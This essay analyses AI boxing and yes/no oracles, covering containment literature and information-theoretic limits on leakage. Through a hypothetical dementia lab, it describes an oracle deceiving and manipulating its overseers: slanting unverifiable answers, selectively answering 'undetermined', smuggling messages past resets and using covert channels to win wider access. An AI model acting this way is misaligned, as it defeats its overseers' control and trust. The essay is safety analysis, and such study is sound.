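# Why a boxed superintelligence might learn about its overseers from yes/no questions and use what it learns to manipulate them

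## The argument in five steps

AI boxing is a proposal for getting useful work out of a powerful and possibly dangerous artificial intelligence while keeping it contained. The machine runs on an isolated computer system, the box, and its only intended contact with the outside is a restricted channel to its human operators. LessWrong, an online forum, names two difficulties: stopping the machine from acting on the world, and stopping it from talking the operators into opening the box. Taking away nearly all of the machine's vocabulary seems like an easy remedy for the second.

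In *AI box question*, a short forum post, the questioner grants that a superintelligence with a text terminal could get a person to do anything, then asks why its operators could not prevent harm by restricting it to a list of answers such as "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". Most of the replies don't address this question directly. One person doubts that anybody will bother with boxes, since people are eager to give current systems full access to the web. Another points out that developers need far more from a machine than a few outputs, if only to debug it, and that somebody else could steal it and run it unsafely. These are fair reasons to doubt that any laboratory will ever run such a box properly. But even if one did, there is an argument that the machine could still get its way through one-word answers. The argument depends on what the machine can learn from the questions.

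*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes a range of oracles, from machines that answer any question to experts in one field that answer only yes, no or unknown. A yes/no oracle is at the narrow end of that range. Its overseers are the people who ask the questions, read the answers and decide whether to change its restrictions. A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including understanding people.

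A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A yes/no answer therefore carries at most one bit, and allowing a third answer, such as "undetermined", raises the maximum only to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But ten yes/no answers can identify one possibility among 1,024, and twenty can identify one among about a million.

Information leaks into the box when the machine learns about people and their world from questions, data or the design of the box itself. It leaks out when the machine influences the world through its answers or through people observing it. The yes/no rule limits only what comes out. Overseers can still write questions in ordinary sentences, as long and detailed as they like, and the rule doesn't restrict what those questions reveal.

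### The five claims and a laboratory

The argument consists of five claims:

1. Questions carry information about the people who ask them.
2. A capable enough reasoner can build from that information a model of human biology, thinking and desires.
3. With such a model it can choose answers that the overseers will accept, and that also win their trust and steer their decisions.
4. Overseers give a system they trust wider channels and more power.
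5. The machine has some reason to do this.

If all five hold, then restricting a superintelligence to "yes" and "no" does not by itself make it safe to consult.

In a hypothetical case, a medical laboratory wants to use a boxed superintelligence to find a drug that slows dementia. The designers taught the machine mathematics, physics and chemistry but nothing about people, hoping that it could not manipulate them without that knowledge. The overseers type questions, and a lamp on the box lights green for yes, red for no and amber for undetermined.

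The overseers first ask whether a certain molecule binds to a certain protein, and they include the protein's sequence. Next they ask whether 40 milligrams once a day would keep the drug above some threshold in the blood of a 70-kilogram adult. The machine now has evidence that the creatures outside have blood, weigh around 70 kilograms and live by a daily cycle. Then the overseers ask whether the drug would slow memory loss in patients over 65 without raising their risk of stroke. The machine can infer that these creatures age, that their memories fail, and that they fear some harms enough to weigh them against others. A week later somebody asks whether the evidence is strong enough to start a trial before the funding review in March, which reveals money, institutions, a deadline and some impatience. Nobody in the laboratory meant to teach the machine any of this. It is much less clear how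 far the machine could get by piecing these facts together, since knowing what an adult weighs is far from knowing what would reassure a tired chemist.

The overseers already know the answers to half of their first two hundred questions, and the machine gets all of those right. An honest oracle would do this, but so would a manipulative one, since correct answers to questions the overseers can check earn their trust without any loss to the machine. Eventually the laboratory has to act on an answer it can't check. (If the overseers could check everything, they would hardly need the machine.) Suppose two compounds look equally promising, there is money for only one trial, and the overseers ask whether compound A is the better candidate. Suppose also that the truth is nearly even, so that neither answer would ever look like a lie. Compound A is a pill that requires a yearly visit to the doctor,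 while compound B needs hourly dose adjustments based on more measurements than any human team could follow. The machine answers no. The laboratory chooses B, and a few months later somebody proposes connecting the machine to the patients' monitors so that it can help adjust the doses.

Restrictions begin to loosen with that proposal, without the machine having to ask for anything. In *What's the problem with Oracular AIs?*, a forum discussion about the same kind of device, one participant observes that whatever makes an AI less able to do harm tends to make it less useful by about as much. If so, every restriction makes the machine less useful to the laboratory, and the people who notice the loss can cite a growing record of correct answers when they argue for fewer restrictions. They connect the monitors, and later they let the machine add a sentence of explanation to each answer, because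 a red lamp alone is a poor basis for treating a patient.

The machine's motive for learning about its overseers and manipulating them is a separate question. Its training may have rewarded it for answers that overseers marked as useful, so that more data about them and more influence over them could bring more reward. Whether a given training scheme creates this incentive is a question to study with formal models.

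The laboratory's records could look exactly the same if the oracle were honest. An honest oracle would also pass the tests and might sincerely judge B the better compound, and the overseers would be right to trust it. They cannot tell the two cases apart by rereading the answers, which is a large part of why the argument is hard to dismiss and also makes it hard to confirm.

The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. A machine that learned from human writing, as present language models do, already has a good deal of its model of people before anyone asks it a question, so keeping the questions bland would protect the laboratory very little. The machine could also do harm before its restrictions are loosened, since one wrong answer would be enough if it steered the laboratory towards a drug with a slow and hidden toxicity. The overseers' growing trust would give the machine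 the chance to do more than a one-bit answer allows. The claim about trust is the only one that is wholly about people, and it could be true of ordinary software too.

The argument needs all five claims to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each claim had a four-in-five chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The claims are not really independent, since a more capable machine is more likely both to model its overseers and to steer them. Still, the conclusion that a yes/no box *may* fail needs much less support than the conclusion that it *will*, and the two are easy to confuse.

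### Lampson, Drexler and Vinge

The concern about narrow channels comes from computer security and is older than the debate about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program did not pass the data to its owner. In the crudest leaks, the program keeps the data until its owner calls it, or writes the data to a file that the owner can read. More subtly, it can encode data in the bill for its services, because the owner must get a copy. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but cutting it to zero takes much more drastic measures. The program can also vary its ratio of calculation to input and output, which changes the computer's performance in ways that another program on the same machine can detect and decode. This signal is noisy,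 but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and the effect on performance as a covert channel, one that nobody intended to carry information at all. He put files and other shared storage in a third class. Yampolskiy applies the distinction to AI in *The AI containment problem*, giving a text terminal as a legitimate channel and a cooling fan that the machine can control, and so use to send Morse code, as a covert one. In the dementia laboratory, the colour of the lamp is a legitimate channel, about as narrow as a channel can be. The time the lamp takes to light is a covert channel, and it may carry more information than the colour if the overseers record it to the millisecond.

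Two remedies in Lampson's 1973 note fit an oracle poorly. The first is to make the confined program memoryless, so that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. That would stop the dementia laboratory's machine from combining Tuesday's question with Monday's, but not from studying one long question closely. The second, which Lampson called masking, is to have the caller determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Overseers can mask the timing of answers by releasing each one after the same delay, but they cannot mask the answer itself, because if they could determine it beforehand they would have no reason to ask. Closing the channel altogether would not help either. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes, called a completely leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". That leaves the note's less demanding alternative, which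 is to accept some leakage but limit it, in this case to one bit per question.

A more important difference is that the program in the 1973 note has an outside accomplice who knows the code it signals in. The boxed AI has no accomplice and does its damage through overseers who read its answers in the ordinary way and act on them. This is closer to a danger that Lampson mentioned and set aside, that the program "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but noted that a customer who gets incorrect outputs at least has evidence of the fault. When overseers ask questions whose answers they can't check, they get that evidence late, if at all.

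Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and Yampolskiy both trace the idea of sealing up a superhuman machine to the engineer Eric Drexler. But the sealed container that Drexler describes in detail in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, is a thumb-sized device for experiments with assemblers, molecular machines that build things atom by atom and in some cases copy themselves. Layers of sensors and a shell of diamond composite surround a work space no wider than a human hair, and if anything punctures the sensors, a charge incinerates the contents. The device lets information out while keeping dangerous machinery in. Useful designs reach the outside world only after a public review of their safety.

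Drexler thought simple replicators would be easy to contain because they "will have no intelligence". The precautions for containing them don't address the information that a manipulative machine would use. For AI, the same book relies more on diversity, with systems built from many independent parts and intelligent machines that check one another. Drexler also warns about what he calls social AI, meaning systems that understand human speech and wishes, and compares the threat to the damage that terrorists and demagogues do with only human intelligence. Nearly thirty years later, his *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) focused on safe access to superintelligent problem-solving.

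Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical", and argued for this with a thought experiment. You are a prisoner in your own house, with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Ten years of your time would be a little over five minutes of theirs. Vinge called a mind like this, human in quality but faster, "weakly superhuman", and expected strongly superhuman minds to be profoundly different.

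The story is persuasive partly because the prisoner is a human being, who already understands human beings and already wants to get out. The story therefore assumes two of the five claims, that the machine can model its overseers and that it has a motive. The prisoner also gives advice, which can convey far more information than a coloured lamp. Speed helps less than it seems to, too. A fast thinker has longer to choose each answer, but it also waits more than eleven days of its own time for every second its masters take over the next question, and waiting doesn't give it facts it lacks. Vinge came near this point when he asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog, at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

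His argument about the pressure to loosen restrictions is stronger. The essay also considers building rules into the machine instead of confining it. It predicts that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The dementia laboratory would face the same pressure if a rival had already connected its own machine to the monitors.

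### What can test each claim

Conceptual arguments like these can reveal a flaw in a design, or show that nobody has blocked a certain path, but they can't establish how likely a machine is to take that path. Other kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument more directly. Information theory can measure how much a question reveals and how much information an answer can carry. This tests the claim about questions and puts an upper limit on steering through answers, but it doesn't show what a mind would infer from the bits it receives. Thought experiments about very powerful reasoners working from very little data address that issue, as do controlled experiments in which people or existing AI systems try to infer someone's traits and purposes from sparse signals. The controlled experiments are solid evidence about minds of roughly human ability, but people disagree about how far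 the results extend to a superintelligence.

Formal models can help show whether a machine would have a motive to manipulate its users. They define the machine's reward exactly and work out whether manipulation would increase it, so their results apply to a real system only as far as the definition fits that system. Role-played escapes, in which one person plays the boxed AI and another its guard, test whether talk alone can get somebody to open the box. However, the player can use whole sentences and is no cleverer than other people. Controlled experiments on advice and persuasion can measure how much a system influences people's decisions and how much they come to trust it. Deployed systems offer the best evidence on whether people give more power to machines that have worked well for them, and real incidents sometimes show what such machines do with that power. But most of those systems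 write free text, and many have internet access, so they provide little direct evidence about a machine with three coloured lights.

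## What the containment papers say about questions and answers

The yes/no rule limits what comes out of a box. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that a secure box would also have to limit what goes in, and he began with a box that nobody talks to at all. Its designers build an AI inside a virtual world, a simulation whose laws stop anything done inside from affecting the world outside. They watch the AI for as long as they like before deciding whether to release it. He called the ideal form of this arrangement, in which nothing leaks out, the leakproof singularity. (The singularity is the runaway growth in intelligence that might begin once machines can design machines cleverer than themselves.)

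The ideal fails once the designers observe the simulation, which they must do to get anything from it, because whatever they observe affects them. They presumably also have some way of giving the AI more access to the world, since many of its benefits depend on that. The AI can therefore get out if its behavior leads its observers to give it that access. To do that, it has to know something about them. Chalmers thought a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model our psychology, even if nobody ever spoke to it. He concluded that the designers must stop information from leaking in. They should not communicate with the AI or give it information about people, and they should remove as many design quirks from its world as they can.

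Chalmers didn't expect this to work completely, because people will have designed the AI's world and the design is evidence about them. If that world stores quantities in powers of ten, for example, its makers may have ten fingers. Even without such hints, a superintelligence might plan for the mere possibility that it has designers. Chalmers wrote of a superintelligence confined to a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

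Some information will almost certainly leak in, but it is doubtful that this would be enough to manipulate the overseers. A machine that works out that people have ten fingers is still far from knowing what would persuade a particular engineer to open a connection, and the essay doesn't describe how it would get from one to the other. Much of the essay's confidence comes from defining superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. With a gap that wide, few people would confidently set any particular limit on what the machine could do. But the argument is much weaker for a machine that is only somewhat cleverer than we are, and Chalmers agreed. He thought virtual worlds could let people observe such machines for an initial period without handing them control, and that this was almost certainly safer than building them with bodies.

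Overseers break Chalmers's rule against communication when they ask a yes/no oracle its first question. As a compromise, they let information in and hope that very little gets out. Chalmers expected designers to loosen the restrictions on machines that seemed to have the right properties, first by allowing limited communication and later by connecting them to physical systems. The plan is sensible, but it makes the argument's fourth claim, that overseers give more power to systems they trust, part of the safety procedure.

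### Controlling what the machine learns

How much a question reveals to the machine about people depends on its subject. Overseers can ask about the strength of an alloy purely in terms of physics. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in *Thinking Inside the Box* that social and economic questions require telling the machine about human behaviour and even physiology. For example, a machine can hardly judge whether a sugar tax would reduce diabetes without facts about appetite, money and the pancreas.

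In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) listed information that might aid the escape of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine roughly as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The list includes personal details about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, and manuals for the machine's own hardware and software. A more sophisticated machine could learn psychology from novels, and one that can run experiments might learn about its surroundings without books. Babcock and his colleagues still thought it easier to hide information from a boxed machine than to keep secrets in a deployed product, because the researchers control everything the boxed machine learns from.

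This secrecy conflicts with value learning, another way of making AI safe, in which developers try to teach a machine what people want so that it will pursue the same things. The machine needs a great deal of information about human preferences, which it could also use to manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some subset of this information might be enough for value learning but too little for manipulation. They didn't identify one, and they expected value learning to make secrecy less effective. The conflict affects ordinary oracles too, because a medical oracle that doesn't know that patients dislike pain will recommend some needlessly painful treatments.

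Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considered restricting the input less useful than restricting the output, or than resetting the machine after each run. His reason comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A reasoner can turn this idea into a prior, a set of probabilities to start from before seeing any evidence. It gives every program p a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and then adds up the weights of all the programs that produce the data x:

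P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

Short explanations count for more, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and Armstrong assumed that any superintelligence would approximate it better than people can. It could then use a question to draw conclusions its overseers would never think of. They would have no way of knowing how much they had revealed, or even that they had made a mistake.

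This argument shows that the overseers can't measure the leak, not that the leak is large. The length of a question still limits how much information it can contain, so a cautious laboratory could assume that each question leaks as much as its length allows, and keep its questions short. Armstrong also made an exception for "certain closed situations" in which people can know what they are giving away.

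Drexler tried to design situations of roughly that kind, starting with a machine that knows almost nothing. The "MDL" in the title of his 2015 report stands for minimum description length. Engineers use an AI that can improve other AIs to rewrite a learning system to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn a wide range of subjects when taught. Facts take up space, so the smallest learner leaves most of them out. It doesn't need to store vocabulary, for example, and it can't guess the missing words later, because nothing in mathematics determines whether the people outside speak English or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language.

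The engineers then teach each copy of this learner one narrow subject and control what goes into the lessons, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. If every task starts from the same saved state, a copy carries nothing over from one task to the next. People also don't need to talk to these specialists directly. In his design for an engineering system, a separate component discusses the job with the user in ordinary language, another turns the result into a formal specification, and the specialists work from that.

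In the dementia laboratory, the remark about the March funding review would stop at the interface, and the chemistry specialist would receive only a molecule and a protein. This is the most direct answer in these papers to the claim that questions reveal information about the people who ask them. It works less well for tasks that involve people more closely. The specification for a cargo drone contains little information about human bodies, but one for an airliner has to include the seats, which are shaped to fit passengers. Drexler acknowledged that some tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He wrote that, with informal knowledge of the world, how much a system could infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

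The interface also has to know the user's language and preferences, so the design moves knowledge of people into one component but doesn't remove it. That may be harmless if the component is a fairly simple translator, but a superintelligence with its own aims would be in an ideal position there to manipulate the user. Drexler assumed that engineers could set up these controls before any of the systems began working against them, and warned that combining safe specialized systems could still produce a risky one.

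### Three answers and a reset

Overseers who can't make their questions harmless can still restrict the answers. Armstrong expected that a machine limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would need considerably longer for social engineering (getting past a safeguard by influencing the people who operate it). Each additional answer, and each additional option within an answer, gives the machine another chance to pass on part of a secret message. Letting it state a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk, although the overseers might need fewer follow-up questions. He added that no restriction of this kind stops the machine from using the content of its answers to push human development in a particular direction.

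Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noticed in 2012 that even a run of "undetermined" answers could manipulate the people asking. Suppose a dementia laboratory is choosing between research on clearing a protein from the brain and research on calming the immune system. The machine shows a green light for yes, red for no and amber for "undetermined". It answers questions about the protein with green or red, but nearly every question about the immune system with amber. Within a year most of the chemists have moved to the protein work because the machine is more useful there. They can't point to a single false answer. To show that an amber light was dishonest, they would have to prove that the machine could have worked out the answer, and they don't know what it is capable of. Removing the amber light would force the machine to guess when it really couldn't tell, and its deliberate false answers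 could then pass for honest mistakes.

Steering like this takes many answers, but making the machine forget everything after each one might not prevent it. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined a design by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the oracle can answer only yes or no and the overseers reset it after each answer. He concluded that the oracle might in principle still smuggle out a message that would help it escape or otherwise influence the world, but that it remains unclear whether a machine could do this in practice.

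A reset erases the machine's memory, but the laboratory's later questions can still reveal what it decided earlier. When a chemist asks how to manufacture compound B in bulk, the machine can infer that the laboratory has chosen B, perhaps on the machine's earlier advice. The machine can also be consistent without a memory, because the overseers consult the same machine after each reset and it can work out how it would have answered on other days. If it is disposed to discourage work on the immune system, it will do so on Thursday without remembering that it did so on Tuesday. A reset is much more effective against plans in which each step depends on how people reacted to the previous one.

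Sending an exact message would be harder than giving all the answers a slant. To spell something out in yeses and noes, the machine has to give the answers its code requires, true or not. If the code is unrelated to the truth, about half of those answers will be false, and the overseers may catch some of them. Häggström therefore thought the outcome depends on subtle issues about how the machine can conceal its dishonesty. One way would be to save its false answers for questions whose answers the overseers can't verify before acting on them.

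### Safe questions

Overseers could avoid this danger by asking only questions on which a lie would do little damage. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol for keeping the box leakproof, based on what he called safe questions. A question is safe if people could find the answer without the machine's help. It should also have two answers that seem equally likely beforehand, so that the reply fits into one bit, and a group of experts can review it before anyone asks it.

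His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and they seem about equally likely to succeed. The scientist asks the machine which to try first. If its advice is wrong, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later.

Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who chooses between them by tossing a coin will need three years with good luck and six with bad luck, or four and a half on average. An honest oracle that knows the answer can reduce this to three years, while a hostile one can raise it to six. The hostile oracle therefore adds an average of a year and a half compared with the coin, and the worst it can do is match an unlucky toss. Many people would die of cancer during that delay. Still, few proposals in this debate put such a clear limit on the harm, and this limit doesn't depend on how clever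 the machine is.

The limit depends on the scientist testing the second cure if the first fails, and on the cures being alike in every other respect that matters. The dementia laboratory's choice between compounds A and B meets neither condition, because the laboratory could pay for only one trial and only B gave people a reason to connect the machine to the monitors. Even if the laboratory could pay for both trials, the first drug to succeed might become the standard treatment, and the machine would then have influenced much more than the date.

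The requirement of even odds means the machine can't talk the overseers out of a well-founded belief, since they don't have one. But it means neither answer will surprise them, so a lie will look as plausible as the truth. A long series of safe questions is also riskier than any one of them. Ten coin tosses would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a particular research programme, whereas the machine could produce the one it wanted every time.

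A more practical objection is that few useful questions would qualify. A superintelligence is most valuable when people can't find the answer themselves, and the rule excludes those cases. For example, the overseers couldn't ask whether the design for a more powerful AI was safe unless they had another way to find out. They would mostly ask what order to try things in. Those answers would still be very useful, because much of the cost of research comes from trying things that don't work, and a laboratory that always started with the right candidate would soon be far ahead of its rivals.

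The same success would make the rule harder to keep. After a few good choices, somebody will suggest asking about five candidates instead of two. Later the laboratory will want to ask something that people could settle in thirty years instead of three. "People could find the answer" is a matter of degree, so no single request has to look like a violation. The experts who review the questions will have seen the same successes, so they may be more willing to approve them.

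Babcock and colleagues doubted that researchers would accept such restrictions to begin with. They called a method heavy containment if strong theoretical reasons suggested that even a superintelligence couldn't get round it. Their examples included limiting the output to a small number of yes/no questions and securely shuffling the answers before releasing them, presumably so that the machine couldn't use their order to send a message. In a race to develop AGI, a team that used heavy containment would fall behind. They also feared that researchers would be able to work with a system only up to a point, and that somebody would then break an essential part of its security to get round a limitation.

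They were a little more hopeful about the choice of overseers. Only a few people need to deal directly with the machine, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, which most companies can't do with a whole workforce. But those few would face extremely clever trickery while under the stress of high stakes. One of them might also release the machine deliberately, for ideological reasons. The act that releases it could even look harmless, especially to somebody who doesn't understand what plugging in a particular device would do. At the time, role-played escapes had given some information about how a machine might talk people into releasing it on purpose, but nobody had explored how it might get them to do so by accident. The dementia laboratory is closer to the second case, because its staff think they are improving a treatment when they connect the monitors.

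The best reply to these objections is that the protocol was only meant to gain time. Yampolskiy wrote that it "might delay" the harm while humanity benefited from the machine. In a later essay he called long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. The 2017 guidelines, which he co-authored, were bolder and credited him with ways of limiting communication so that even a superintelligence could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous. The modest claim that the protocol gains time is much easier to defend. How much time it gains will depend mainly on how long people keep following it, which could be only briefly in a laboratory that is short of money or close to a cure.

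### The case for building an oracle anyway

Armstrong accepted most of the pessimism about boxes but still recommended them, because a well-designed box prevents physical escape and leaves social engineering as the only way out. Designers can also add other safeguards. He also argued that a safe oracle is easier to define than a safe agent that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about what an independent AI should do with the world, but they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

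Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had already argued that such a wish is hard to turn into a working machine. An oracle needs goals to decide what to find out, how to think about a problem and which of all the possible answers to give, although some people propose oracles because they think a machine that only answers questions wouldn't need goals. It also can't literally obey an instruction to affect the world only through its answers, because any computer moves electrons and may spin a disk. Somebody has to specify which effects count, and the machine may categorize the world very differently from its programmers. He concluded that building an oracle would take much of the same difficult work as building an AI with good values, not that it was impossible.

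This weakens Armstrong's argument but doesn't refute it, because an oracle could be hard to specify but still easier than an independent agent. Yudkowsky's point about goals also supports only part of the argument's fifth claim, that the machine has some reason to manipulate people. A machine that aims to answer well has a reason to seek information and better methods, but not necessarily to influence its overseers.

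Another defence is to use the box for testing instead of advice. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from the worry that even testing a machine of human-level intelligence may be unsafe, because the machine might tamper with the tests or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. A container would let researchers study the machine while they look for a more lasting kind of safety. Overseers could probably keep to a yes/no rule more easily for a few months of tests than for years of medical research. However, a machine that wants to be released would also try to pass the tests, so good results would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

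Overseers can also restrict the subject of the questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) discusses oracles that work in a single field. It treats computer algebra systems, which solve equations and calculate integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics, and proposes connecting them to theorem provers, which check every step of a proof from the axioms. Mathematical questions reveal little about the people who ask them, but a long series of questions about factoring large numbers would suggest that someone outside has secrets to protect.

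Mathematics has a further advantage, because overseers can check a proof without trusting the machine. But a proof is far longer than one bit. A yes/no oracle could only tell them whether a theorem is true, and they would have to trust its answer. The laboratory could instead have a simple program check the proof and report only whether it is valid, so that nobody reads anything the machine has written. That program would have to withstand any attack a superintelligence might put in the proof.

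Sarma and Hay thought flaws in a mathematical oracle would not be especially risky as long as people used it only for mathematics. The danger comes when the oracle is part of a larger AI system, which might exploit those flaws to give people answers that are difficult to verify. Many important questions also have no mathematical form. The dementia laboratory could turn parts of its chemistry into calculations, but it could not prove mathematically which side effects an elderly patient would tolerate.

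For questions whose answers have no proof, Armstrong suggested asking the same question of several oracles that can't communicate with each other. A lie would succeed only if they all happened to tell the same one, which is unlikely if they differ in design and motives. He wanted to keep each oracle ignorant of the others' motives, which he considered a rare case where restricting the input is useful. He also suggested checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the machine has given them.

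The yes/no rule undermines the practice of comparing oracles' answers. If the overseers ask how many milligrams of a drug to give, there are many wrong answers, and two oracles that lie independently will seldom choose the same one. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie about it will agree. Comparison can still expose a single liar among honest oracles. But the overseers can't rely on it if the oracles have a common interest in what the laboratory does next, and oracles with different goals might all benefit from wider channels and more computing power.

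In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that he would want to build a constrained oracle if superintelligence were only about a decade away. An oracle would be simpler than a general agent, and people would have a better chance of controlling it. Russell was comparing it with other kinds of superintelligence that somebody might build in the same decade, so it only has to be safer than they are. But a developer with so little time would probably also have competitors close behind, and the pressure to loosen the restrictions would be greatest then.

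## How many bits a question gives away and an answer can carry

The containment papers describe information leaking into and out of the box, mostly without measuring it. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies the measure. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before one learns what it is. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

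H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually predictable. Similarly, if the overseers in the dementia laboratory are already 90% sure that a molecule binds to a protein, the lamp's green or red light gives them about half a bit on average. It gives them a full bit only when they think both answers are equally likely.

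A question can carry far more information than its answer. If the machine expects one of 1,024 equally likely questions, reading the one that arrives gives it log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Its yes/no answer returns at most one bit, or 1.58 bits if the overseers allow an amber light as a third answer. With a million equally likely questions, the machine would gain about 20 bits from reading one.

Those bits need not have anything to do with people, though. What matters for manipulation is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, write it as

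I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X,C)

where H(X,C) is the entropy of the pair. If X and C are unrelated, the entropy of the pair is just the sum of the other two, and the mutual information is zero.

For example, suppose the machine thinks the laboratory is as likely to have a deadline as not, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty about the deadline. It also believes that a laboratory with a deadline would ask about shortening the trial 80% of the time, and one without a deadline 20% of the time. Once it sees whether the overseers ask, it is 80% sure one way or the other, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it has gained 0.28 bits about the people outside.

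The machine might learn less from a much longer question. If the overseers throw ten-sided dice to produce a 300-digit number and ask whether it is prime, the digits contain nearly 1,000 bits, but these describe only how the dice landed. About the overseers, the machine learns only that somebody uses decimal numbers and is interested in primes. A mention of "patients over 65" would reveal far more. In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Mckernon and Shovelain similarly argue that bits are hazardous only if they are relevant to a hazardous action. Overseers could therefore safely give a machine plenty of data if they could tell which bits were relevant.

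### Questions written in English

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated how much information English contains by having someone read part of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guess the next letter until they got it right. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses needed, Shannon calculated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A letter would carry 4.7 bits for a reader who knew nothing about English and considered all 26 letters equally likely.

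Later estimates are similar. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites about 1.22 bits per character for English, from an online version of the guessing game. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) replaced the human guesser with language models. The models' results fell within Shannon's bounds with a hundred characters of context, and kept improving slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters.

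A 200-letter question gives a reader of English about 200 bits. A machine that had never seen any English could get as many as 940 bits from it, because it couldn't predict any of the letters. Much of the extra information would concern spelling and grammar, but these are also facts about people. As the machine learned the language and the laboratory's habits, it would predict the questions better and gain fewer bits from each. This decline shouldn't reassure the overseers, because it happens only as the machine learns more about them.

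Singling out one person among about eight billion takes only 33 bits, since log₂ 8,000,000,000 is about 32.9. If a question reveals which laboratory is asking, and that laboratory has 30 staff, the machine already has 28 of those bits. It needs fewer than five more to work out who is typing, and it could probably get them from a few weeks of that person's phrasing and favourite subjects.

However, this calculation assumes the machine has something like a directory of people. A machine that learned from human writing may have one, at least for people who publish. A machine that knows only mathematics, physics and chemistry has no list of eight billion people to search, so it could tell the chemists apart without knowing anything else about them.

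### Why overseers can't measure the leak

To cap the total mutual information between its questions and its staff, a laboratory would need to know the probabilities the machine uses. In the deadline example, the overseers could calculate the 0.28 bits only if they knew that the machine's probabilities were 80% and 20%.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) of the shortest program that produces x, offers a way to define information without probabilities. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) defines the information that y contains about x as

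I(y:x) = K(x) − K(x|y)

where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y to work from. Let x be a full description of the laboratory's staff and y a question. If having the question makes the shortest description 40 bits shorter, the question contains 40 bits about the staff. Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare the two theories and find that this quantity, averaged over a probability distribution, agrees with Shannon's mutual information. But Kolmogorov's version also applies to a single question, which is what worries the overseers.

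No program can calculate K for every input. A file compressor can find a short description of some data, but in general nobody can be sure that it is the shortest. For example, an ordinary compressor can't find the pattern in a million digits of pi, although a few lines of code will generate them. The leak is the difference between two values of K, so an estimate of it could be too high or too low.

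This is why Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, thought overseers couldn't know how much they were giving away. Suppose the dementia laboratory labels its samples with codes that a spreadsheet generates from the date and the technician's staff number. The codes look random to the overseers, so they count them as harmless. A better reasoner might find the rule and learn who worked on which days. A question's length limits how much it can reveal, but the limit of 940 bits is more than 28 times what it takes to single out a person, so it does little to protect the overseers.

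Mckernon and Shovelain are more hopeful about limits of this kind, and call the approach input boxing. If escaping requires a certain amount of information about the outside world, then a machine with less than that amount can't escape, however intelligent it is. They base this on a theorem that Touchette and Lloyd proved about controllers, devices such as thermostats that act on a system:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

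Here ΔH_open is the most that a controller can reduce the system's entropy without observing it, and ΔH_closed is the reduction it can achieve with observation. Each bit the controller learns about the system lets it reduce the entropy by at most one more bit. In the simplest case, the system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that doesn't know the state can't make the result any less uncertain. If it learns the state, which is one bit of information, it can produce a 0 every time.

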